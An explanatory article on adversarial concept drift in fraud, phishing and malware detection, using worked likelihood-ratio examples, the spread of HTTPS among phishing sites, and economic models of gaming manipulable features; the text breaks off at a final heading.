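# When attackers change what a feature means: adversarial concept drift in fraud, phishing and malware detection

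## What does it mean for a feature to change its meaning?

Banks use machine learning to tell genuine card payments from fraudulent ones, browser makers to tell real login pages from phishing copies, and antivirus companies to tell harmless programs from malware. The models learn from past cases known to be honest or malicious. Attackers find out, by guessing or testing, which properties make a case look honest, and give their own cases those properties. Once enough attackers do this, those properties no longer indicate honesty as they did during training. Researchers call this adversarial concept drift, and it is one reason such models get worse with age.

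When someone makes a purchase online, the shop's fraud system has at most about a second to approve the payment, reject it or pass it to a human reviewer. It uses recorded properties called features, such as the product, the amount and the type of device. The label is whether the payment was later found to be honest or fraudulent, and it often arrives weeks afterwards, when a cardholder disputes the charge. A detector is a model that turns the features into a score. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Microsoft's fraud work, describes the detector's task as estimating P(Y=1|X), the probability of fraud given the features.

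### Two ways to split the same payments

An invented shop receives 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. As one feature, the system sets a "recognised device" flag when the device appears to be one the customer has used before. The flag appears on 90% of honest payments and 10% of frauds, so 8,910 honest payments and 10 frauds have it, while 990 honest payments and 90 frauds do not. Fraud therefore makes up 0.11% of payments with the flag and 8.3% of those without it.

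Those four counts, as shares of all payments, make up the joint distribution P(x, y): how often each feature value x occurs together with each label y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often a feature value turns up, whatever the label. Here the flag turns up on 89.2% of payments. P(y|x) is the chance of each label given the feature value, which here means the 0.11% and the 8.3%. A detector tries to learn P(y|x), which is also what people loosely call a feature's "meaning".

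The same counts can also be split as P(y) × P(x|y). P(y) is how common fraud is (1%), and P(x|y) is how often each kind of payment carries the flag (90% and 10%). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses both splits to classify how new data can differ from training data, based on which factors change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Suppose honest and fraudulent payments from unrecognised devices both double. The flag now appears on only 80.5% of payments, and the shop has more risky payments to deal with. But the risk of any given kind of payment has not changed, so the detector's scores remain correct.

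In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Mao and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who find a loophole and then place many more orders. If frauds in the invented shop double to 200 in 10,000 payments and 10% of them still carry the flag, the fraud rate rises to 0.23% among flagged payments and 15.5% among unflagged payments.

Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(y|x). González and colleagues point out that label shift also changes P(y|x), although it may seem not to because the classes themselves stay the same. If fraudsters behave exactly as before but more often, a detector's scores therefore still need recalibrating.

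The likelihood ratio separates the two situations. It measures how much more common a feature value is among malicious cases than among honest ones. Bayes' rule, written in odds, puts it next to the general level of fraud:

odds of fraud given x = overall odds of fraud × likelihood ratio of x

The likelihood ratio is 10% over 90%, or one ninth, when the flag is present, and 90% over 10%, or nine, when it is absent. Label shift changes the overall odds, which multiplies the odds for every kind of payment by the same number. When a feature changes its meaning in the sense that matters for attackers, the likelihood ratio itself changes.

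### Fraudsters move to recognised devices

The fraudsters in the invented shop now find a way to pay from recognised devices, so 70 of the 100 frauds carry the flag instead of 10. Honest customers behave as before, and fraud is still 1% of payments.

| What happens | Payments with the flag | Fraud among flagged | Fraud among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 89.2% | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| Payments from unrecognised devices double (covariate shift) | 80.5% | 0.11% | 8.3% |
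| Frauds double (label shift) | 88.4% | 0.23% | 15.5% |
| Fraudsters move to recognised devices | 89.8% | 0.78% | 2.9% |

The fraud rate rises about sevenfold among flagged payments and falls by almost two thirds among unflagged ones. Label shift alone cannot move the two rates in opposite directions. For label shift alone to bring the rate among flagged payments to 0.78%, the overall fraud rate would have to rise from 1% to 6.6%.

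The flag's overall frequency has moved by 0.6 of a percentage point, less than in either of the harmless-looking rows above it. The share of frauds with the flag rose by 60 percentage points, but only one payment in a hundred is a fraud, so the overall frequency rose by a hundredth of that. As long as the amount of fraud stays the same, fraudsters cannot shift any feature's frequency by more than their share of the traffic, so rarer fraud is harder to detect this way. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists a change in P(y|x) as the one basic type of drift that nobody can observe without outcome labels, and argues that fraudsters exploit this by matching the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

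Suppose the shop sends every payment with an estimated fraud risk above 5% to human reviewers, and its detector uses only the flag. Before the move, reviewers see the 1,080 unflagged payments, which include 90 of the 100 frauds. Afterwards they see 1,020 payments, nearly as many, but only 30 of the frauds. The number of frauds that go through without review rises from 10 to 70. Retraining on fresh labels would correct the estimates but not fix the rule. Only 2.9% of unflagged payments are now fraudulent, which is below the 5% threshold, so the retrained detector would send nothing to review.

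The flag is still evidence of honesty, but much weaker evidence than before, because its likelihood ratio has risen from one ninth to seven ninths. If 90% of frauds carried the flag, the ratio would be exactly one, both groups would contain 1% fraud, and the flag would be useless. Above 90%, a recognised device would be slight evidence of fraud.

### What to call it

Specialists would not agree on what to call the change in the last row of the table. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use a definition that depends on the direction of causation. If the features cause the label, a change counts as concept shift only if P(x) stays fixed. If the label causes the features, P(y) must stay fixed instead. They put card fraud in the first group because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Under that classification,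 the 0.6-point change in P(x) means the example is not concept shift, and it falls into a leftover category that they considered impossible to solve at the time. If the label causes the features, the example fits their definition of concept shift exactly. That direction seems more natural here, because a fraudster decides to steal before choosing a device.

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that the causal condition is worth having. They argue that in many real tasks some features influence the label, some result from it and others merely share a cause with it, and that many learning systems use only the correlation. They define a "concept" as the whole distribution P(x, y), so any change in it is concept drift. They call a change in P(y|x) "class drift", or "pure class drift" when P(x) stays the same. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020)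 also counts a change in either P(x) or P(y|x) as concept drift, and observes that in many applications both change together. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), which studies phishing detection, calls this "dual change". Strictly, the invented shop is an example of dual change.

Security researchers tend to use the term "concept drift" even more loosely. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a paper on malware detection, defines covariate, label and concept shift separately, but follows the field's custom of calling all three concept drift because they are hard to separate in a finite sample. That is a fair reason, but it means readers can't tell from the term alone whether a malware study measured new kinds of program, a larger share of malware, a feature whose meaning changed, or some mixture. Only the narrow sense, a change in P(y|x), singles out what attackers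 do to the recognised-device flag, and even then one has to set aside any general rise or fall in fraud.

Data managers already use "semantic drift", which might seem the obvious name here, for an unrelated problem. The content of a data field changes while its structure stays the same, often because developers altered one part of an application without knowing what else depended on it. For example, a price field that used to exclude tax might now include it. This can happen without an attacker, and the fix is to correct the field. In the shop, by contrast, the system still computes the flag as it always did.

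### What a feature records and what it predicts

The flag should record that the device in use belongs to the customer, and that fact should in turn predict that the payment is honest. Either of these steps can fail while the other holds.

Websites commonly recognise a device by its fingerprint, a combination of details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts. If a fraudster copies a customer's fingerprint into his own browser, his payments will also be flagged as coming from the customer's device. The flag then no longer shows whose device was used. A payment from the customer's real device is still as good a sign of honesty as before, but the system cannot tell which payments come from it.

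A scam works differently. The fraudster telephones the customer, pretends to be her bank and persuades her to make the payment herself, from her own phone. The flag is correct: the device is hers. What has failed is the prediction, since a payment from the customer's own device can now be a fraud. (The padlock that browsers show for encrypted connections failed in this second way once phishing sites had encryption too.)

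In the invented shop, either copying or scams could account for the 60 additional frauds with the flag. Suppose the original ten came from customers' own devices. With copying, those ten remain, and 60 of the other 90 frauds now show a stolen fingerprint. With scams, 70 frauds come from customers' own devices and no fingerprint is false. The four counts of flags and labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to investigate the frauds to find out which has occurred. The difference matters because a fingerprint that is harder to copy would restore the flag's usefulness if the cause is copying, but would do nothing if it is scams.

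Medical imaging has a published version of this distinction. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) places an unobserved fact, the patient's anatomy, between the disease and the scan. "Acquisition shift" is a change in how the anatomy becomes an image, for instance through a different scanner. "Manifestation shift" is a change in how the disease shows itself in the body. Making the hidden anatomy explicit, the paper argues, separates cases that people would otherwise conflate. The device's true owner plays the part of the anatomy in the payment example. Write z for that owner, and the share of frauds with the flag becomes

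P(flag | fraud) = sum over z of P(flag | z, fraud) × P(z | fraud)

Copying raises the first factor for devices that are not the customer's. Scams raise the second factor for devices that are.

Unlike a new scanner, which alters the images of sick and healthy patients alike, copying alters only the fraudulent payments. The flag still records device ownership as accurately as before on the 99% of payments that are honest, so an engineer who checked its accuracy on genuine customers would find no problem.

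### From evasion to a change of meaning

Evasion means altering one malicious case so that a fixed detector scores it as honest. A fraudster who copies a fingerprint to get one payment through has evaded the detector but barely changed the relation between flag and fraud. Going from ten flagged frauds to 11 raises the fraud rate among flagged payments from 0.112% to 0.123%. In a shop with a million payments, a single case would have no noticeable effect on the rate.

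Sixty such cases in 10,000 payments produce the sevenfold rise, even if every fraudster does the same thing as the first. Together, these cases also affect legitimate customers. A customer who pays from her own laptop, as she has for years, now belongs to a group whose fraud rate is seven times what it was. A bank that updates its detector has reason to trust her flag less, and somebody with a brand-new phone looks safer than before.

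Evasion also differs from a change in meaning because it is relative to a particular detector, while a feature's meaning depends on the whole population of cases. Each can therefore occur without the other. If a detector has learned a poor estimate for a rare combination of features, an attacker who finds that combination can get through even though the relation between the features and the class has not changed. Conversely, fraudsters might all move to recognised devices and still get caught because of their delivery addresses. The device flag would then have lost most of its value, but the detector's results would look little worse.

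Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, connect the two. They say attackers first probe the deployed detector to learn how it behaves, then generate cases that it will accept, and as these cases accumulate they change the distribution of the data. They describe three marks of adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the detector in use, and it is meant to subvert that detector. They count a change as drift only if the detector's performance drops, so the fraudsters with the suspicious addresses would not qualify. That seems too strict for anyone who wants to know which features can still be trusted, but the first two marks are useful for telling attackers' work from ordinary change.

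Ordinary change can look similar. Suppose that many honest customers buy new phones in the same month, so that 80% of honest payments carry the flag instead of 90%, while fraudsters behave as before. The fraud rate among unflagged payments drops from 8.3% to 4.3%, and both P(y|x) and the likelihood ratio change. The fraud rate among flagged payments distinguishes the two cases. It barely moves here, from 0.11% to 0.13%, but it rose sevenfold when fraudsters moved to recognised devices.

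Sethi and Kantardzic, following earlier work, call the extreme of this process "data nullification". Attackers learn enough about the training data to mimic honest cases perfectly, so the two classes overlap. Retraining on the existing features can no longer separate the classes, and the defenders must find new features. The flag, taken alone, reaches this point when 90% of frauds carry it.

### The assumption that fails

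Supervised learning usually assumes that the data a model receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. A detector can still work when some parts of that assumption fail, as the covariate-shift row of the table illustrates, but it will not work unaided when P(y|x) differs between training and deployment. Mao and colleagues express this failure as an inequality between the fraud probabilities at times t and t+1. A model trained on data up to time t applies the earlier probability to a payment at time t+1, and they call this the root cause of incorrect prediction. More data from the old period will not help, because even an exact estimate of the old 0.11% would now be wrong by a factor of seven.

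Some corrections for shifting data need no new labels, but they assume that some other part of the data distribution stays fixed. Tasche (2026) writes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate shift and label shift are arguably the most popular such assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with. He also reports criticism that they are insufficient for common tasks. Neither assumption holds in the example of the invented shop.

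A standard correction for covariate shift weights each old example by the new frequency of its feature values divided by the old frequency. Flagged payments would get a weight of about 1.01 and unflagged payments about 0.94. Since every payment within a group gets the same weight, the fraud rates within the two groups stay at 0.11% and 8.3%, and the detector learns nothing new from the reweighted data.

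The label-shift correction does worse. One method that González and colleagues describe, "adjusted classify and count", estimates how common a class is in unlabelled data from the share of cases a classifier picks out and its known hit and false-alarm rates. Here, a missing flag is the alarm. In training, it caught 90% of frauds and 10% of honest payments. The method assumes those rates still hold, so from the new share of unflagged payments, 10.2%, it estimates a fraud rate of (10.2% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 0.25%. The true rate is still 1%. An analyst who relied on this method would report that fraud had fallen by three quarters, when seven times as many frauds were escaping the alarm.

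## How do attackers change what a feature measures?

The fraudsters in the invented shop could not look inside the detector, so they needed another way to learn that a recognised device helps a payment through. Much of this kind of knowledge is public. Banks and security companies teach people how to tell honest websites from fakes, and phishers can read the same advice. For years it included "look for the padlock", the browser symbol for an encrypted connection. Krebs on Security (2018), a news site about computer crime, recalled that advice and explained why it had stopped working. *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites*, an article by the security company Trend Micro, told readers to treat misspellings as a red flag, and a phisher can learn from the same article to check his spelling.

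Attackers also learn from refusals. A fraudster whose payment is declined learns that something was wrong with it, but usually not what. Some refusals are more specific. In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for a password, so a phisher who opened his own page could see that it was flagged for lacking encryption and that encrypting it would remove the warning.

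Attackers can get past a detector by trial and error, without working out its rules. Sethi and Kantardzic describe adversarial drift as starting with deliberate probing, but if phishers try many kinds of page and repeat whatever brings in passwords, the features that get pages past the defences will spread even if nobody probes the detector deliberately. An attacker who copies a bank's website in every detail also copies the features that matter to the detector, and doesn't need to know which they are.

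### Four ways to look honest

The simplest way is to obtain a genuine mark of trust. A website needs a certificate before a browser will show the padlock, and for the most basic kind, called domain-validated, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018), from APWG, an industry association that collects reports of phishing, describes a phisher who bought a domain on 31 January 2018, got a free certificate for it and immediately put up an imitation of PayPal's site. The certificate was genuine because the phisher controlled the domain.

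An attacker who cannot obtain a mark of legitimacy may be able to take over something that already has it. Extended-validation certificates require a much stricter check of the applicant's identity than other certificates do. PhishLabs, a security company that counts phishing sites for APWG, found no attackers who had obtained one in the second quarter of 2021, but it found two phishing sites on hacked servers whose owners had them, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021).

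Attackers can acquire age in the same way. Phishers often register a domain shortly before they use it, so domain age is consistently among the strongest predictors in the earlier studies reviewed by Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*. But a phisher who breaks into a ten-year-old website gets a ten-year-old domain, and a fraudster who steals an old customer account gets its clean history.

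Attackers can use an old domain without breaking into a site by putting a phishing page on a free hosting service. A page that went up this morning can then share a domain that the provider registered years ago. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, gathered 33,387 observations of phishing pages between April and August 2026, of which 45% were on free hosting services. They leave domain registration and similar evidence out of their comparisons for free-hosted pages because it describes the provider.

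Attackers can also get the victim to produce the honest-looking behaviour. In payroll diversion, a scammer poses as an employee and asks the company to pay that person's salary into a different account. A payroll clerk who believes him makes the change from her own computer under her own login, as she would for a genuine request. Agari, a company that tracks email scams, told APWG that such requests made up 3% of the business email scams it saw in July 2020 and 24% in the second quarter of 2021. Scams in which a bank's customer makes the payment herself work the same way.

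The remaining way is to imitate the signal, as the fraudsters who copied browser fingerprints did. LogoKit, a phishing tool that APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2020* (2021) describes, fetches a company's logo and fills in the victim's email address on the login page. The page looks familiar because people are used to seeing their address filled in on sites where they have logged in before.

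Imitation is the only one of these methods that makes the recorded value of a feature false. In the other cases the record is accurate, because the phisher does control the domain on his certificate, the hacked domain is ten years old, and the clerk did change the payroll.

The methods also differ in how many attackers can use them. Any phisher can get a free certificate, but hacked servers with extended-validation certificates are scarce. A cheap, widely available method therefore does more damage to a feature than a clever one that few attackers can use.

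### How phishing sites got the padlock

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that third parties can't read it. Anyone can own the domain in the address bar, whether or not the browser shows a padlock.

Even so, the padlock used to be a fairly good sign of honesty because website owners had to buy their certificates, which, as Trend Micro points out, made HTTPS expensive for phishers. *Harvesting SSL Certificate Data to Identify Web-Fraud* (2009), which described itself as the first comprehensive study of certificates, proposed detecting fraudulent sites from the details of their certificates. Some phishers were already using HTTPS to avoid arousing suspicion, a trend the paper called alarming.

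The share of phishing sites with HTTPS was below 1% in the third quarter of 2015 (PhishLabs, 2017) and 2.81% a year later (PhishLabs, 2018). In the third quarter of 2017, PhishLabs examined 54,631 phishing sites and found HTTPS on almost a quarter of them. A year later, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2018* (2018) put the share at 49.4%, up from 35.2% in the previous quarter.

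The share of phishing sites using HTTPS kept rising for two more years. It was 58% in the first quarter of 2019, and PhishLabs reported 74% for the last quarter of that year. It reached 84% at the end of 2020, then slipped to 82% in the second quarter of 2021, which APWG thought might mean that encryption had peaked across the web. The share varied by country, and in Brazil it was 70% that quarter. By 2026, Çolhak and colleagues described valid and often free certificates as routine on phishing pages.

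One figure in this series is doubtful. In 2018 PhishLabs gave the share for the third quarter of 2017 as 31.20%, but its own post at the time and APWG's report had both said almost 25%. The higher figure is probably for the fourth quarter, for which APWG reported more than 30%, according to Proofpoint's *New APWG Phishing Statistics Hint at a Focus on Targeted Attacks*.

### How much evidence was left in the padlock

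A likelihood ratio also depends on the share of legitimate sites with HTTPS, which was rising too. PhishLabs cites data from the certificate provider Let's Encrypt showing that the share of pages loaded in Firefox that used HTTPS rose from 45% at the end of 2016 to 65% in November 2017.

Nearly all page loads are of legitimate pages, so this share can serve as an estimate for legitimate sites. But it counts visits, so a bank with a million visitors affects it far more than a village football club does, whereas the phishing figure counts each site once. The comparison suits a detector inside a browser, which encounters legitimate sites as often as people visit them, better than one that checks a list of domains.

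PhishLabs quotes Let's Encrypt's figures only up to November 2017, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that 80% of page loads on legitimate sites used HTTPS in 2018.

| Period | Phishing sites with HTTPS | Honest page loads with HTTPS | Likelihood ratio with HTTPS | Likelihood ratio without HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 2.8% | 45% | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Late 2017 | 25% | 65% | 0.38 | 2.1 |
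| Third quarter of 2018 | 49.4% | 80% (assumed) | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The ratio for pages with HTTPS rose about tenfold in two years. If one page in a hundred is phishing, the probability that a page with HTTPS is phishing rose from 0.06% to 0.6%. A detector still using the 2016 estimate would understate this probability by a factor of ten.

Honest sites slowed the decline by adopting HTTPS too, which kept the ratio below one. If they had stayed at 45%, the 2018 ratio would have been 1.1, and the padlock would have been slight evidence of phishing. Their adoption also made a missing padlock more suspicious. Between late 2016 and late 2017, the share of honest page loads without HTTPS fell by more than a third, from 55% to 35%, while the share of phishing sites without it fell by less than a quarter, from 97% to 75%.

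In the invented shop, only the fraudsters changed, and the likelihood ratio of a missing flag dropped from nine to three. The padlock's absence, however, became stronger evidence while its presence became weaker evidence.

The conclusion about pages without HTTPS depends more on the assumption of 80% than the conclusion about pages with HTTPS does. The 2018 ratio for pages with HTTPS was at least 0.49, its value if every honest page had HTTPS, and at most 0.76 unless honest use had fallen from its 2017 level. The ratio for pages without HTTPS exceeds its 2016 value only if the honest share was above about 71%, which is plausible because that share had risen 20 percentage points in the previous year. For 2021, no assumption is needed to show that the padlock was weak evidence that a page was honest. HTTPS was on 82% of phishing sites, so the ratio for its presence was at least 0.82.

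Phishing sites increasingly used HTTPS, so a rule that blocked every page without it would have caught 97% of them in 2016 but only 18% in the second quarter of 2021. John LaCour, PhishLabs' founder, said in 2018 that the presence or lack of encryption "doesn't tell you anything about a site's legitimacy". This was sensible advice for shoppers, who might otherwise have trusted a padlock on a fake bank, but it was too strong, because a login page without HTTPS had probably become more suspicious than ever.

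The choice of honest sites for comparison can matter as much as the date. Pelekoudas and colleagues looked up certificates for three groups of Danish domains and found them for 270 of 762 phishing domains (35%), 1,110 of 1,260 popular domains (88%) and 825 of 2,000 unpopular ones (41%, though the paper prints 42.6%). When phishing domains are compared with popular ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 for having a certificate and 5.4 for lacking one. The ratios are 0.86 and 1.1 when the comparison is with unpopular domains, so the feature is almost useless there.

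The Danish percentages need caution because the researchers took the certificates from a commercial database that may miss recent or rarely seen ones, and phishing domains tend to be both. They also treated unpopular domains as legitimate only because nobody had reported them. But phishing domains often resembled little-visited legitimate ones on several other features too. A detector trained on famous websites will misclassify small businesses' sites even if phishers change nothing.

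Old datasets still reflect what a certificate used to indicate. The UCI Phishing Website dataset, published in 2015 and covering about 11,000 sites, remains a common benchmark for phishing detectors. Çolhak and colleagues object that it contains only precomputed features, without the underlying pages or certificates. Researchers therefore cannot go back and extract a certificate's issuer or apply a different rule for turning certificates into numbers.

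The age of the UCI table is another problem. PhishLabs found HTTPS on fewer than 1% of phishing sites in 2015. Because the table's data all come from the same period, a model trained on part of the table and tested on the rest can score well by relying on a relationship between HTTPS and legitimacy that no longer exists.

### Did classifiers cause the change?

Phishing classifiers commonly use HTTPS or certificates as features, but the evidence favours explanations other than classifier evasion for the rise in phishing sites that use HTTPS.

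The browser warnings of January 2017 are the most likely trigger for the rapid rise. Netcraft, an internet security firm, saw the number of phishing sites with HTTPS triple within a few months, and SecurityWeek reports that their share of all phishing sites rose from roughly 5% to 15%. Netcraft said only that the timing suggested a link. It also noted that Internet Explorer and Edge showed no such warnings, so phishing pages without HTTPS could still fool many people.

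Netcraft also offered an alternative explanation. The same warnings pushed owners of legitimate sites to adopt HTTPS. Phishers often put their pages on hacked legitimate sites, so the number of phishing sites with HTTPS would have grown even if phishers had not chosen to use it.

Phishers' use of hacked sites cannot easily account for the whole rise in HTTPS among phishing sites. If phishers hacked sites at random, their use of HTTPS should have grown roughly in step with everyone else's. Between late 2016 and late 2017, the share of page loads using HTTPS grew by less than half, while the share of phishing sites using it grew about ninefold. This comparison is not decisive, because small, badly maintained sites are probably easier to hack and may have adopted HTTPS later and faster than the most visited sites.

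PhishLabs has more direct evidence. In the third quarter of 2017, nearly three-quarters of the HTTPS phishing sites aimed at two heavily targeted brands were on domains that phishers had registered themselves. Among all phishing sites in 2016, the figure was slightly under half. If phishing sites had certificates only because phishers had hacked sites that already had them, self-registered domains should have been less common among HTTPS sites. However, phishers who target those two brands may register their own domains more often than other phishers do, with or without HTTPS, which weakens the comparison.

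A phishing page on a self-registered domain works without a certificate, so someone must have seen a reason to get one. According to PhishLabs, phishers wanted to look trustworthy to their victims. In an informal poll by the company, more than 80% of respondents believed the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate, safe or both, and Chrome at the time labelled HTTPS sites "Secure". In its annual report, PhishLabs (2018) blamed years of mistaken teaching that people could trust HTTPS. *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself* (2020) also found that phishers were increasingly exploiting this belief, while teaching materials still relied on categories of deceptive web address from 2007.

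The poll measured what people believed about the padlock, not whether they were more likely to enter a password when they saw one. It is therefore better evidence for PhishLabs' account of why phishers wanted the padlock than for the claim that the padlock worked.

So many phishers could act on that wish because free certificates were available. In the second quarter of 2021, 90% of the certificates on phishing sites were domain-validated, a kind that is usually free. By then, phishers may not have needed a reason to get a certificate. LaCour had told APWG a few months earlier that certificates were "virtually the default setting" for websites.

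None of these accounts mentions a learned classifier. PhishLabs comes closest, remarking that HTTPS makes some browsers less likely to flag or block a phishing site. A browser warning is a very simple detector with a published rule that anyone can satisfy, and phishers who adopted HTTPS to avoid it did cause adversarial drift. The rest of the rise in HTTPS phishing would probably have happened even if nobody had trained a model to recognise phishing. It also lacks the first of Sethi and Kantardzic's marks of adversarial drift, that only the malicious class changes, because legitimate sites were moving to HTTPS at the same time.

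The padlock is a poor test case because it helps phishers fool both people and software. A change that makes a page less convincing to people but harder for software to find is better evidence. The security company Axur reported such a change in Brazil. In 2019, 67% of the phishing domains in its samples contained or imitated the name of a real brand. By the last quarter of 2020, 63% of the domains that phishers registered contained neither a brand name nor an enticing word such as "sale", according to APWG.

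Phishers gave up something useful when they dropped the bank's name from the address, because the name helps to fool the bank's customers. APWG attributes the change to avoiding detection, since defenders can easily search for telltale words. APWG did not ask the phishers, but this explanation fits the facts better than a wish to persuade victims.

Why phishers adopted HTTPS affects what defenders can do, but not the detector's immediate errors, which depend only on how many phishing and honest sites now have the padlock. If phishers had bought certificates to fool classifiers, companies could have made certificates less attractive by giving them less weight. But phishers had good reason to use HTTPS whatever the classifiers did, as long as browsers warned about pages without it and customers trusted the padlock.

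### Clumsy language after language models

Bad spelling was once as familiar a sign of phishing as the missing padlock. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that phishing had until recently been easy to spot because it was full of spelling and grammatical errors, but that phishers were increasingly polishing their text. The article gave no count, so it does not show how far the change had gone, but it does show that the change began at least five years before ChatGPT. Language models therefore cannot have started it, though they have removed most of the remaining obstacle, since a phisher who writes poor English can now get fluent text for almost nothing.

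Language models made fluent writing a weaker sign of honesty, as free certificates had done to the padlock. Both signals had worked because they required money or effort that honest organisations were more willing to spend than phishers, and they weakened when that requirement disappeared. Honest people can use the new tools too, so the effect again depends on how both groups use them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of phishing messages and 5% of legitimate ones used to contain obvious errors. The likelihood ratio for phishing was then 12 for a message with errors and 0.42 for one without. If phishers start using language models and only 10% of their messages still contain errors, the ratios become 2 and 0.95. Errors are now weak evidence of phishing, and clean text is almost no evidence that a message is legitimate.

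If honest writers then adopt the same tools and their rate falls to 1%, the ratio for an error rises back to 10, almost its old value. But a filter that relied on errors would still catch only one phishing message in ten, down from six. The honest messages it stopped would presumably come from people who write without a language model's help, many of them in a second language.

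## Why does relying on a feature make it less informative?

Phishers wanted the padlock because browsers and shoppers relied on it. The more a detector treats a feature as a sign of legitimacy, the more an attacker gains by acquiring it. Economists have modelled this mostly for people who are not criminals, such as borrowers who open and close accounts to improve their credit scores. Their models show how a feature becomes less informative as decisions depend on it more, and why a detector fitted to the latest data will usually rely on such a feature too much.

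### Natural behaviour and gaming ability

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers people who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. A person's natural action is what she would do if nobody judged her by it. Her gaming ability is how easily she can raise her action above that level when doing so benefits her. An observer sees only the action she takes, which depends on both. A student's high test score may come from a good education or from coaching for that particular test, and a product's high rating may come from pleased customers or from a seller who buys reviews.

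When little depends on the action, few people game it, so differences in what people do mostly reflect their natural actions. As more comes to depend on it, skilled gamers change their actions more than others do. Frankel and Kartik show that, as the stakes rise, the action therefore reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

They also find that letting more observers see an action can make it less informative to those who already saw it. Suppose a second chain of shops starts to rely on the same device-recognition service as the first. A copied device fingerprint now works at both chains, so more fraudsters will pay for one, and the first chain's flag becomes less reliable even though that chain has changed nothing.

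### The linear case

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a version simple enough to calculate by hand. A designer, such as a lender or a search engine, wants to know each person's natural action η (eta) but sees only the observed action x. The designer gives each person a score of βx plus a constant, where β is the weight on the action. People want high scores, and they respond to the weight like this:

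x = η + mβγ

Here γ (gamma) is a person's gaming ability, and m is how easy the action is to game in general. Let m be 1, and let η and γ be independent of each other, each with a variance of 1. The constant takes care of the averages, so the score misses η by (β − 1)η + β²γ, and the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between people. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming. It grows with the fourth power of the weight β because β both encourages gaming and multiplies its effect on the score.

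Before anyone uses x to make decisions, people have no reason to game it, so x equals η and a weight of 1 fits the data perfectly. Once the designer uses that weight, people start gaming x and the error rises from 0 to 1.00, the same as if everyone had been given the average score.

The designer now collects new data and refits the weight. The slope of a regression of η on x is their covariance divided by the variance of x, which is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight people were responding to when they produced the data. A weight of 1 therefore leads to 0.5. People game less in response to 0.5, so x tracks η more closely in the next round of data and the weight goes back up to 0.8.

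| Stage | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit, on ungamed data | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| First refit | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.313 |
| Second refit | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.450 |
| Third refit | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.291 |
| Fourth refit | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.356 |
| Where refitting settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.318 |
| Best weight to commit to | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.289 |

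Frankel and Kartik report the weights in the last two rows, and the errors follow from their formula. The third refit happens to land very close to the best weight, but the designer cannot tell this from the new data, and the fourth refit moves away again.

### Why the best weight is lower than the data suggest

The table splits the error in two, as Frankel and Kartik do. Information loss is the error that would remain if the designer used the data in the best linear way. Misallocation is the extra error from using the data in some other way.

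At the settling point of 0.68, misallocation is zero because the weight equals the one given by a regression on the current data, so small changes to the weight add little misallocation. Lowering it by 0.01 adds only 0.0004, but it makes people game less, which cuts the information loss by 0.0064. Each further cut reduces information loss by less and adds more misallocation, until the two changes balance at a weight of 0.59.

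If a team refits its model after people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their behaviour gives a new weight of 0.74. On the data already collected, switching to 0.74 would reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258, so a test on recent cases would support the change. Once people had responded to the new weight, however, the error would be 0.370. To keep the better weight of 0.59, the team has to reject a change that its own tests support.

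The decision-maker also needs to be large enough for its choice to affect how people behave. Frankel and Kartik point out that one bank among many puts itself at a disadvantage if it uses credit data less than its competitors do. They expect a competitive market to reach the settling point, and see deliberate underweighting as an option for a dominant search engine or a government.

Committing helps modestly in this example. Refitting alone reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.318, and committing reduces it by another 9%. As long as natural action and gaming ability are independent, the best weight is at least about 79% of the settling point, however easy the action is to game.

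All of this assumes that refitting settles on a stable weight. It does in the worked case, but only because gaming is fairly hard. If m is 3, so that the same weight produces three times as much gaming, the refitted weight ends up alternating between 0.13 and 0.87. The error is 0.76 at the lower weight and 5.2 at the higher one, about five times the error of ignoring the action. Committing to a weight of one third would keep the error at 0.56.

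Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found the same swings in a simulation with three behaviours. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once the simulated people responded to it. Retraining moved the weight on the most easily gamed behaviour from 3.01 to −0.02 and then back to 3.01. The weights were still swinging after a thousand rounds, although each new rule predicted its own training data well. The researchers chose the numbers to show a case where gaming is very harmful, so the size of the error is not a forecast for real systems.

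### When gaming does no harm

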